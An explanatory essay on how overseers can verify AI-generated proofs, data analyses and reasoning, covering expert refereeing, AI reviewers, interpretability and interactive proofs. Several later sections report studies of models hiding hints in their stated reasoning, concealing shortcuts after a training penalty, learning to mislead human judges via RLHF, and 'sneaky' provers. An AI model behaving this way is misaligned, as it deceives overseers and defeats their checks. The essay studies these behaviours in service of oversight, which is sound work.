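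Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how often models' errors coincide after allowing for their accuracy, and found that errors became more alike as models improved. It also found that models used as judges favored models similar to themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them.

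These results come mostly from multiple-choice questions, where one tempting wrong option can mislead people too. But judges also seem to share errors. In Zhou's experiment, the three-model panel passed 55% of the wrong answers. If the three judges had erred independently and equally often, each would have had to pass 82% of the wrong answers to produce that rate.

### What expert referees found

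The best public record of experts trying to find errors in AI proofs comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not published. According to *First Proof* (2026), the organizers encrypted their answers and posted them online before the first round in February. They set no formal grading scheme, and Harvard FAS reports that some of the submitted solutions were nearly impossible to vet. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimates in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models together solved about eight of the ten problems but also produced thousands of pages of worthless output.

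OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company at first thought its proof for the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. People had also chosen some of the submitted proofs from several attempts, which made it harder to judge what the model could do alone.

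The organizers therefore ran the second round themselves, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. They gave four AI systems ten problems and 24 hours, used animal names to hide which system had written each proof, and sent every proof to two or three of 30 specialists. They then published the proofs, the systems' code and logs, and the referees' reports. The problem authors had agreed not to work for AI companies during the project. Donations from such companies helped fund the referees' research, but none of that money went to the editors who made the final decisions.

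Of the 39 proofs, 17 passed and 22 failed. Referees could pass a proof with a small mathematical error only if they were confident that a specialist could repair it without needing another review. The failures included these:

| Subject | AI system | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Quoted a theorem nearly equivalent to the problem from a paper that doesn't contain it |
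| Metric geometry | Momus (Princeton) | Started from two inequalities that fail when both shapes grow by the same factor |
| Random processes | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Used a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere |
| Matroids | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | Relied on a "fact" that the referees think is probably true but that nobody has proved |
| Von Neumann algebras | Momus | Invented a wrong definition of the property it had to prove |

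The error about random processes would be hard for a non-specialist to find, and it affected the step described in the proof as the key point. This fits a pattern the referees noticed across the round, in which AI systems proved routine steps in great detail and skimmed over the hardest ones, often with a false citation or an appeal to "standard arguments". A reviewer with limited time should therefore check the hardest steps first, because checking pages at random would waste much of that time on routine ones.

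The second round also gives an example of correlated error. On a probability problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a UCLA system built on the same model both relied on a similar pair of unproved lemmas, and both cited papers that contain neither lemma. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas. ProofCouncil, which also mainly used that model, avoided the two lemmas and passed. But all three systems missed the known conjecture on which the mathematicians' own solution depends.

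In October's third round, the organizers scored proofs from −1 to 1 and gave 0 for no answer. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering raises a system's expected score only when its proof is more likely right than wrong. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that MerLean, from another academic team, solved four, Anthropic's Siege three and the open-weight system Humanize none. It also says that a proof could pass with minor errors.

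According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege declined to answer five problems, and only three of the five proofs it submitted passed. Declining to answer some problems therefore didn't make its remaining answers reliable. Every proof from Humanize contained major errors. Negative scores can reward a system for expressing doubt, but only if it can detect when its own proof is weak.

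### After publication

Most AI results get no such organized review. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. All three failed because of one mistake, so an overseer shouldn't count papers that build on each other as separate evidence.

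According to Buzzard's post on Xena, none of the three came with Lean code. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 proofs that had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. They note that OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the proofs. Missing prompts matter less for a proof than for a data analysis, but without them outsiders can't easily tell how much help the model had.

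OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices has had a stronger check. The company published it in October 2026 and proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps, down from a previous best of about n^2.37. Timing a program can't confirm this, because the exponent describes how the number of steps grows as the matrices grow without limit. Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that outside researchers have since proved the result again. A mistake in OpenAI's proof would affect theirs only if they had reused the faulty step.

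Those researchers knew what answer to expect. This does no harm in mathematics, where a proof either works or doesn't, but in data analysis a team that knows the expected number may stop looking for bugs as soon as it gets that number. The overseer can reduce this risk by having the second team commit to its result before it sees the first team's.

People can also use AI systems to look for errors in human work. On November 20, the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems they had found using different AI models.

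The speed is impressive, since a person would need weeks to read 940 pages closely. But someone still has to confirm that a reported problem is real. Even a fatal error in Masullo's draft would not be evidence against the hypothesis, because Alpöge's proof establishes it independently.

### Laboratories and data

In physical science, outsiders can sometimes overturn a claim without repeating the experiment. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses AI to plan recipes and robots to mix and heat the powders. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. The AI identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, which records the angles at which a powder scatters X-rays and how strongly it scatters them at each angle.

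Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed those patterns in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that many of the powders were probably known materials in which different elements share the same places in the crystal, whereas the predicted compounds had each element in its own place. The automated analysis had also accepted poor fits between predicted and measured patterns. The A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, agreed that people could analyze the patterns more carefully but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

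If another team had repeated the recipes and run the same software, it would probably have "confirmed" the discoveries. Chemists who had no stake in the result and knew how disordered crystals behave exposed the problem by examining the published patterns. The dispute was also partly about what the A-Lab had claimed. A robot can follow a recipe successfully and still make a material that chemists already know, so an overseer should treat the claim that the recipe worked and the claim that the material is new separately.

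AI agents are making some replication much cheaper. CORE-Bench, introduced in 2024, measures whether agents can reproduce published results using the original code and data. The best agent initially completed 21% of the hardest tasks. By the end of 2025, according to Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 completed 95%. But these tasks mainly test the ability to rerun code, so an agent could get a perfect score while reproducing every mistake in that code.

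PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests something closer to another route by having agents recreate 20 machine learning papers without the original code. The best agent initially scored 21%. That figure is too old to describe current agents, but it shows why a failed replication must be interpreted carefully. Suppose an agent replicates 30% of sound results and 5% of unsound ones. A success favors soundness by 6 to 1, but a failure favors unsoundness by only about 1.4 to 1, because the agent fails on most sound results too. If it replicated 95% of sound results and still only 5% of unsound ones, a failure would favor unsoundness by 19 to 1.

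### When the reviewer is an AI

Skill at producing work doesn't guarantee skill at judging it. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think was only 50% accurate when grading Olympiad proofs, even though it reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Their own method has a model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with its assumptions and conclusion, and then check each module separately. With repeated runs, it found around 90% of the errors in competition-level proofs, about as many as a model that read each proof whole. On research papers, it found significantly more errors than that model did. A proof passed only if every run accepted it, so extra runs could catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. The number of false alarms on the research papers is uncertain, because some apparent false alarms may have been real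 errors that the papers' authors never disclosed.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

This is a serious problem if an overseer asks a model to choose between an AI's analysis and a critic's. Removing the names may not help, because the model might still favor style and reasoning like its own. The overseer can test for this by including pairs that experts have already ranked, some with the human version better and some with the AI version better. In a related design, *QEDBench* (2026) has seven AI judges grade proofs from five models and compares their grades with those of human experts, which helps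 separate a judge's general leniency from its treatment of one model.

Asking an AI reviewer for a specific fault is also safer than asking for a rating. If the reviewer reports that an inequality fails when x is 3, anyone can check by substituting 3 for x. A biased reviewer may still fail to report faults in work like its own, so the overseer should plant faults in AI-written documents as well as human-written ones.

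### Cost, access and silence

Expert review of AI proofs costs far more than producing them. In First Proof's third round, GPT-6 Astra answered all ten problems for $36, or $3.60 each. Thirty specialists met for two days to grade at most 45 proofs, so if they all worked both days, each proof took at least 1.3 days of specialist time. An overseer facing hundreds of claims can send them all to cheap AI reviewers and reserve specialists for the most important claims and a random sample of the rest.

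Some developers also withhold the models that outsiders need to test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts was not available to the public. Readers could check its proofs but couldn't ask it the same questions again to see how often it failed. By contrast, the systems in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) called publicly available models. When a developer won't release a model, a trusted outside team could run the tests on the developer's computers, with the right to publish failures as well as successes.

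Other claims concern events that nobody can repeat. If an AI system explains why a bank collapsed, reviewers can challenge its data and reasoning and check whether the same explanation fits other banks, but they can't rerun the collapse without the supposed cause. A developer's claim about a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars is only slightly easier to test, because reviewers may have to use much smaller models that behave differently.

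A lack of reported faults also doesn't confirm a paper if few people have checked it. More than a month after OpenAI's release, Xena noted that people had not yet run the recommended tests on many of the papers that came with Lean code. Suppose that 10% of such papers contain a serious fault, and that outsiders have carefully read 30% of the papers and caught half the faults in those. If nobody has reported a fault in a given paper, the chance that it has one is still 8.6%. If five independent reviewers had checked every paper, each catching half the faults they could detect, that chance would be about 0.35%, or 1.4% if none of the five could detect a tenth of the faults.

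An overseer should therefore ask reviewers who find nothing to record which parts they checked, how long they spent and what they couldn't follow. The overseer should also record any missing reviews. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a panel of three AI models that checked a false proof. Two rejected it for mathematical reasons and the third returned a technical error, but the software stored all three responses as rejections. Rejecting a proof after a technical error is cautious, but the stored result made it look as if all three models had found a fault. First Proof's organizers handled a similar failure better in their second round. When technical errors left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem, the organizers left the entry blank and explained why.

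## Derivations that a human can follow

Reviewers find mistakes more easily in a derivation they can follow, and they also learn things from it that a pass or fail doesn't show. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that he doesn't need a calculator to reject the claim that 131 times 137 is four million, because the product of two odd numbers is never even. A calculator would give the right answer, 17,947, for this one pair, but the reason covers every pair of odd numbers. Its limits are also clear, since it can't rule out 17,949, which is odd too, and it doesn't apply when either number is even.

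A derivation can also reveal that a system has answered the wrong question. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate was a neural network that nobody could read. Another model produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But the hospitals needed to know who would be safe without that care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts that the team decided against using the neural network, which might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

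Registered predictions would not have caught this mistake. As long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients so intensively, those patients would have kept surviving, and each survival would have counted in the model's favor.

### The dispute over the four-color theorem

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a proof has to be readable. According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same color. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some maps need a fifth color and considering the smallest of them. They showed by hand that this map must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours confirming that each arrangement can be shrunk so that any four-coloring of the resulting smaller map leads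 to a four-coloring of the original. The smaller map must have a four-coloring because the original was the smallest map without one, so the original has one too, which is a contradiction.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can verify it from beginning to end. Nobody could do this for the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem. He concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem relies partly on an experiment with a machine, and has therefore changed what "proof" means.

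Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. On his view, surveyability helps mathematicians find out whether they have a proof, and a computer gives them another way to do so. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker disputed that relying on experiment was new, since someone who does a long calculation on paper also trusts that their attention didn't lapse and that they copied every digit correctly.

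Later events favor the critics on the question of checking. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in 2005, and Hales lists it among formalized results. Nobody can survey that proof either, but a person can survey the rules the kernel uses to check it.

Yet the replies don't resolve a problem that Tymoczko had noticed. A mathematician who surveyed a proof, checking every step, usually also learned why the theorem was true, whereas a kernel only checks the steps. Gonthier's proof made mathematicians surer that four colors are enough without giving them a simpler reason.

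Philosophers disagree about what the second job consists of. Boston Review lists several recent accounts, including one that defines understanding a proof as reconstructing the plan behind it and another that defines it as having the abilities needed to reason successfully. The abilities account is more useful to an overseer because abilities can be tested. A reader who understands an argument should be able to predict which step fails when someone changes an assumption.

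### A proof that its author cannot explain

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises the same problem on a far larger scale. The machine checks leave almost no doubt that it is correct, but Maier wrote three days after its release that nobody could explain it from end to end. Alpöge himself said he had not yet mastered large parts of it.

In his announcement, he said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long and too unreadable to publish. He later admitted that the page count was a joke. Landymore adds that Alpöge suspects most of the real 60,000 pages are unnecessary. The argument's breadth also makes it hard to follow. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and few people know all of that.

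Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked by how "digested" they were three AI-assisted results announced that day. The result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first and had a proof written for people. The paper on the Navier–Stokes equations came second. Its strategy was clear, but it needed more work. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

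The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, but in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) he also predicted that mathematicians would not be satisfied until they could reconstruct the ideas themselves, which would probably take years. Buzzard said more bluntly that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that nobody had drawn any general lessons from the proof about how to do mathematics. That was true, but he was writing two days after the release.

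How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the theorem. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians need only know that it is true to rely on them. A mathematician who wants to extend the theorem needs to understand the proof. Alpöge's proof covers Riemann's function and the Dirichlet L-functions but not the broader families for which mathematicians expect the same pattern, and a kernel's check doesn't show whether the method would work for those. At a 2024 workshop described in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, a group of mathematicians agreed that they didn't mind whether a human or a computer solved their favorite problem, because they just wanted to read the proof.

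Mathematicians get little credit for making proofs readable. In a lecture in the summer of 2026, which McBurnett also quotes, Tao urged them to put less emphasis on being first and more on "proof digestion", which includes exposition, refereeing and finding the right proof to replace the first one. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson makes a more specific proposal, that academics should earn credit for a "motivated explanation" much as they have for proving an open problem. An AI developer that already has its certificate likewise gains little from explaining it, so an overseer who wants a readable derivation may have to require one.

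### Progress toward a readable account

Work on the Riemann proof has gone faster than Aaronson's estimate might suggest. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into three steps:

1. The hardest step puts a ceiling on a weighted sum over the primes. At every point x in certain very long ranges, the sum stays below roughly the square root of x, or x^0.5.
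2. The hypothesis concerns the points where Riemann's function equals zero, and places all the important ones on a line at 1/2. A zero to the right of the line would leave a trace in the sum that the ceiling doesn't allow.
3. A known mirror symmetry then excludes zeros to the left of the line.

Unlike the certificate, even this outline lets a reader see that the conclusion is only as strong as the ceiling. A ceiling of x^0.6, for example, would exclude only zeros with real part above 0.6. Aaronson mentions an earlier AI proof that no zero is more than 3/8 from the line, and a ceiling of about x^0.875 would give that result.

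Two more detailed accounts show why the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis, but neither proves the ceiling itself. Rubinstein posted a 265-page working guide on November 22, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, a version of the ceiling, and then reduces that inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses without proving any of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but states that it does not include the key arithmetic bound.

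It is still reasonable for people to read the part they can follow and leave the rest to a kernel, as long as the statement left unproved in the readable account matches one the kernel has checked.

The rewrite by Sernau and colleagues should help with the missing part. They released both a compact proof and an edition of about 300,000 lines with documentation for human readers. Jay estimates that the compact version's 76,000 lines correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages, but that estimate uses the joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. Using 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Neither number is reliable, because compact code may need more explanation per line.

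According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell. This also makes it easier to follow, because specialists already understand many of the ingredients and mainly have to learn how they fit together. Many mathematicians are interested in the proof, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it.

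### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Instead of asking people to decipher an AI's argument afterwards, developers can train the AI to write arguments that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using grade-school math problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them. Each round of training had two stages:

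1. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct, using solutions whose answers the researchers already knew.
2. The prover learned two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned them for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

The next verifier trained on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones that had fooled the previous one. Over several rounds the verifiers became harder to fool. People who had taken no part in the training, and who worked under time pressure, also became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get answers right, people made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as they had before that training.

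The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. More worryingly, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. The same process that teaches a model to explain therefore also produces a model that is good at misleading people, and the developer has to be sure which of the two it is deploying.

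*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes splitting the work between two models to avoid the loss of accuracy. One trains only to find the right answer, and the other learns to translate that solution into a form that a weaker model can check, without changing the answer. This resembles what Sernau and colleagues did with the Riemann proof.

Both methods need problems with known answers during training. For claims that humans can't check, the overseer therefore has to hope that habits learned on easy problems carry over to hard ones. Relying on this is fairly safe in mathematics, because a reader can check whether each step follows. A radiologist reading a fluent explanation of a scan can't check it that way.

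### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Some knowledge may be easier to show than to write down. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

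The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity, a pattern that is stronger in the lines of play it prefers than in those it rejects. They kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they gave examples of it to a weaker version of the network and checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions. A concept counted as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted human games.

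The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and tried new puzzles involving the same concepts. All four did better the second time. There were only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles. But the result is encouraging because the players had to work out the concepts from examples, with no explanation in words.

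An overseer could try the same thing with the AI system that finds early disease in retinal photographs. The developer would show an eye doctor photographs that the system classifies as clear examples of the disease, next to similar ones that it classifies as healthy. If the doctor could then predict how the system would classify new photographs, the doctor would have learned some of its method.

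However, a doctor could learn to predict the system's answers without learning to detect the disease. The chess study counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer to each puzzle, so a player could have scored well by copying a habit that doesn't win games. Likewise, a doctor might match the system's answers by recognizing the camera that the hospital uses for high-risk patients. That would still be useful, because a doctor who notices the camera can point it out.

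### Descriptions of a model's inner workings

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. A large model contains millions of artificial neurons, too many for people to examine, so researchers have trained AI assistants to describe them. In 2024 Dami Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce trained a small model to write a short description of the inputs that make a neuron fire. A second model used the description to predict when the neuron would fire on other text, and the researchers compared those predictions with the neuron's real activity. The small model's descriptions scored better than the much larger GPT-4's.

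This tests a description without relying on how plausible it sounds. The test is imperfect because the describer could learn phrasings that suit the predicting model more than a human reader. To test a claim about cause, researchers can also change the neuron's activity and see whether the answer changes as expected.

Transluce used the method on a well-known mistake in which language models rank 9.11 above 9.8. The descriptions pointed to neurons associated with dates and Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so the model seemed to be treating the numbers as verse references. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer more often. Testing only the model's outputs could have revealed the mistake, but it would not have shown so quickly which other numbers might cause it.

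Such evidence can still be a poor guide to how a model behaves. Basu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model descriptions of medical cases and used a simple probe to read its internal activity. The probe distinguished dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly (98.2% on a standard measure), but the model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the dangerous cases. The 53-point gap is rough because the two percentages measure different things, but the information was clearly present and the model often failed to act on it.

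*The Open-Box Fallacy* cites this gap in arguing that interpretability should inform a decision to deploy an AI system but not settle it. A hospital relies on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw permission when it lets a surgeon operate, and it doesn't need a theory of how the surgeon's brain works. The paper proposes similar conditions for AI: approval for a specific use, independent checks, monitoring, a named person who answers for harm, a way for affected people to appeal, and a plan for withdrawing approval. If one is missing, strong evidence on the others can't make up for it.

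The surgeon comparison is imperfect because colleagues can reasonably assume that a surgeon who operates well under supervision will try to do the same without it. That assumption is less safe for an AI system, however good its record. Evidence from inside the model might reveal that it would aim for something different when unsupervised, so this evidence is worth seeking even when the model's behavior looks good. For now, it is better grounds for refusing a deployment than for approving one, because signs of a hidden aim should stop a deployment, but investigators who find none may have looked in the wrong place.

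### Whether a model's stated reasoning is its real reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their conclusions come with what looks like a readable derivation. A complete mathematical proof supports its conclusion however the model found it. Other reasoning is valuable only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. If a model recommends denying someone a loan, for example, the overseer wants to know whether the stated reasons led to that recommendation.

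Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favored a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. They also trained models in settings that rewarded choosing a wrong answer indicated by a hint. The models learned to exploit the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

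Those models are now old, and the test may have been unusually hard on them. Taking a hint needs no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the hidden task harder in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When the task needed several steps, the models had to write those steps down, and a monitor could read them. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), from OpenAI, found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. It also found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

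This makes written reasoning more useful for catching elaborate misbehavior than for detecting a simple bias. Its usefulness also depends on how developers train the model. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, though much of the change was in what the model wrote rather than what it did. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

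A calculation shows how such rates affect the evidence. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of its tasks and never mentions one it didn't take. The overseer reads its reasoning and finds no mention of a shortcut.

| Share of shortcuts that the model doesn't mention | Chance that clean reasoning hides a shortcut |
|---|---|
| 11.2% | 1.2% |
| 36.4% | 3.9% |
| 75% | 7.7% |

Reading the reasoning is a strong check at the first rate, but it hardly improves on the overseer's initial 10% at the last, which is about the rate Chen and colleagues measured for hints given to Claude. The overseer can estimate the rate by planting hints and shortcuts, just as they can measure a reviewer's skill by planting errors. They have to repeat the measurement after each round of training, because Google's error shows how far the rate can move.

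### When explanations become more convincing than correct

A model can also learn to write explanations that persuade people of wrong answers. This is a form of reward hacking, since developers commonly train models on human approval. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They had people judge answers that a model gave before and after such training. The model answered questions about long passages and programming problems, and the judges had three to ten minutes for each answer.

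After training, people approved more of the model's answers, but it was no better at the tasks. The judges passed 65% of wrong answers to the reading questions, up from 41%, and 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, but for the reading questions it had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and more of the wrong ones passed the simple tests that the judges tried.

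With more time, the judges might have caught more errors, but overseers are often short of time too. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) found that language models' explanations helped people check facts faster but led them to accept claims when the explanation was convincing and wrong.

An overseer shouldn't treat the feeling of having understood as evidence. They can ask readers to use the explanation on a task the model hasn't discussed, such as predicting the answer to a changed problem or finding a planted error. If readers who saw the explanation do no better than readers who didn't, the explanation has only made them more confident.

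### When there is no short derivation

Some true claims have no derivation that a person could read. For any limit on proof length that a program can calculate from the length of a statement, some provable statement has no proof within the limit. Otherwise, a program could test whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to the limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all statements, even just those about whole numbers.

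This doesn't identify which statements they are, and a long first proof is weak evidence that a statement is one of them. Five days after Alpöge's release, the 17 million lines had shrunk to 76,000. So an overseer should treat "there is no shorter explanation" as a claim that needs support, at least until someone has seriously tried to find one.

If the attempt fails, a partial derivation may be enough. The AI system can present a short argument that rests on a few clearly stated lemmas, each backed by a certificate too long for a human to read. An overseer who follows the argument knows what the conclusion depends on, but not why each lemma holds. For the retinal photographs there may be no lemmas to certify, and the doctor would then have to rely on registered predictions and any concepts the system managed to teach.

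A person can also question the system about details without reading the whole argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proves limits on the chance that a person who does this accepts a false claim, whatever the model replies. In the paper's example, a conference organizer checks a schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random, such as a speaker's free times, and comparing each with the schedule. The limits hold only if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, so questions that just ask the model to clarify something don't count as evidence.

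More checks don't always make a review better, because people make mistakes. Suppose a schedule must meet 50 requirements and breaks one of them. The organizer has to check 48 requirements to have at least a 95% chance of finding the broken one. But if the organizer wrongly sees a problem in 1% of checks and rejects the schedule after seeing one problem, a schedule that meets every requirement would pass all 48 checks only 62% of the time.

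Random checks work far better when any error would affect many of the possible checks. For the product of two large matrices, a simple random test exposes any wrong answer at least half the time, so 20 independent tests have less than a one-in-a-million chance of all missing it. Most arguments lack this property, and one false step in a long proof normally affects only a few of the places a reader might check.

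## Interactive proofs and the theory of debate

The random test for matrix products, which the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, shows how much overseers gain from choosing their own questions. Suppose an AI system claims that C is the product of two matrices, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying A by B in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The overseer can do this instead:

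1. After the system has committed to C, flip a coin 1,000 times to make a random column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and reject the claim if this differs from the answer in step 2.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, so one round takes about 3 million. A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r.

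If C is wrong, at least one entry differs from the true product. Suppose that entry is in column 7 and the other 999 coin flips are already fixed. Changing the seventh flip changes the gap between the two answers in that entry's row by the size of the error, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two outcomes. A wrong C therefore passes at most half the time. After 20 rounds, or 60 million multiplications, its chance of passing is at most 1/2^20, less than one in a million.

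This limit holds for every wrong matrix, even if an AI system designed the matrix to deceive. But it fails if the system can predict the coin flips. A system that knew the seventh flip would give zero could fill column 7 with errors and pass.

The test can work even for people who make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give a matrix example in which five random checks meet their reliability targets, while direct multiplication with the same total effort does not. But they assumed, rather than measured, how demanding each task is for a person.

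### Questioning a single prover

Freivalds' test needs only one message from the AI. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a much more powerful but untrusted prover a series of questions, then accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier must almost always accept a true claim from an honest prover (completeness) and almost always reject a false claim, whatever the prover does (soundness).

An overseer can confirm some claims by questioning an AI, even when the AI has no certificate to hand over. Suppose an AI system with a chemical sensor says that two white powders differ, but the overseer can't tell them apart. The overseer secretly flips a coin to choose a powder, puts it under the sensor and asks which one it is. If the powders are the same, the system can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty right answers in a row are therefore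 strong evidence that the powders differ, even if the overseer never learns what the difference is.

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a far more general result. He proved that a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a fast verifier of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes finding the best move in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

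The method turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "a and b" becomes a × b, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. A long logical claim then becomes a claim about a polynomial, which the verifier can also evaluate at other numbers, such as 7. This exposes lies because two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the verifier picks a point at random from a billion billion possibilities, a false polynomial will almost certainly give the wrong value.

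The original theory of interactive proofs allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real prover has. Researchers later developed doubly efficient proofs, in which an honest prover needs only a feasible amount of computing and the verifier needs far less. People can use these proofs to check computations run on someone else's computer.

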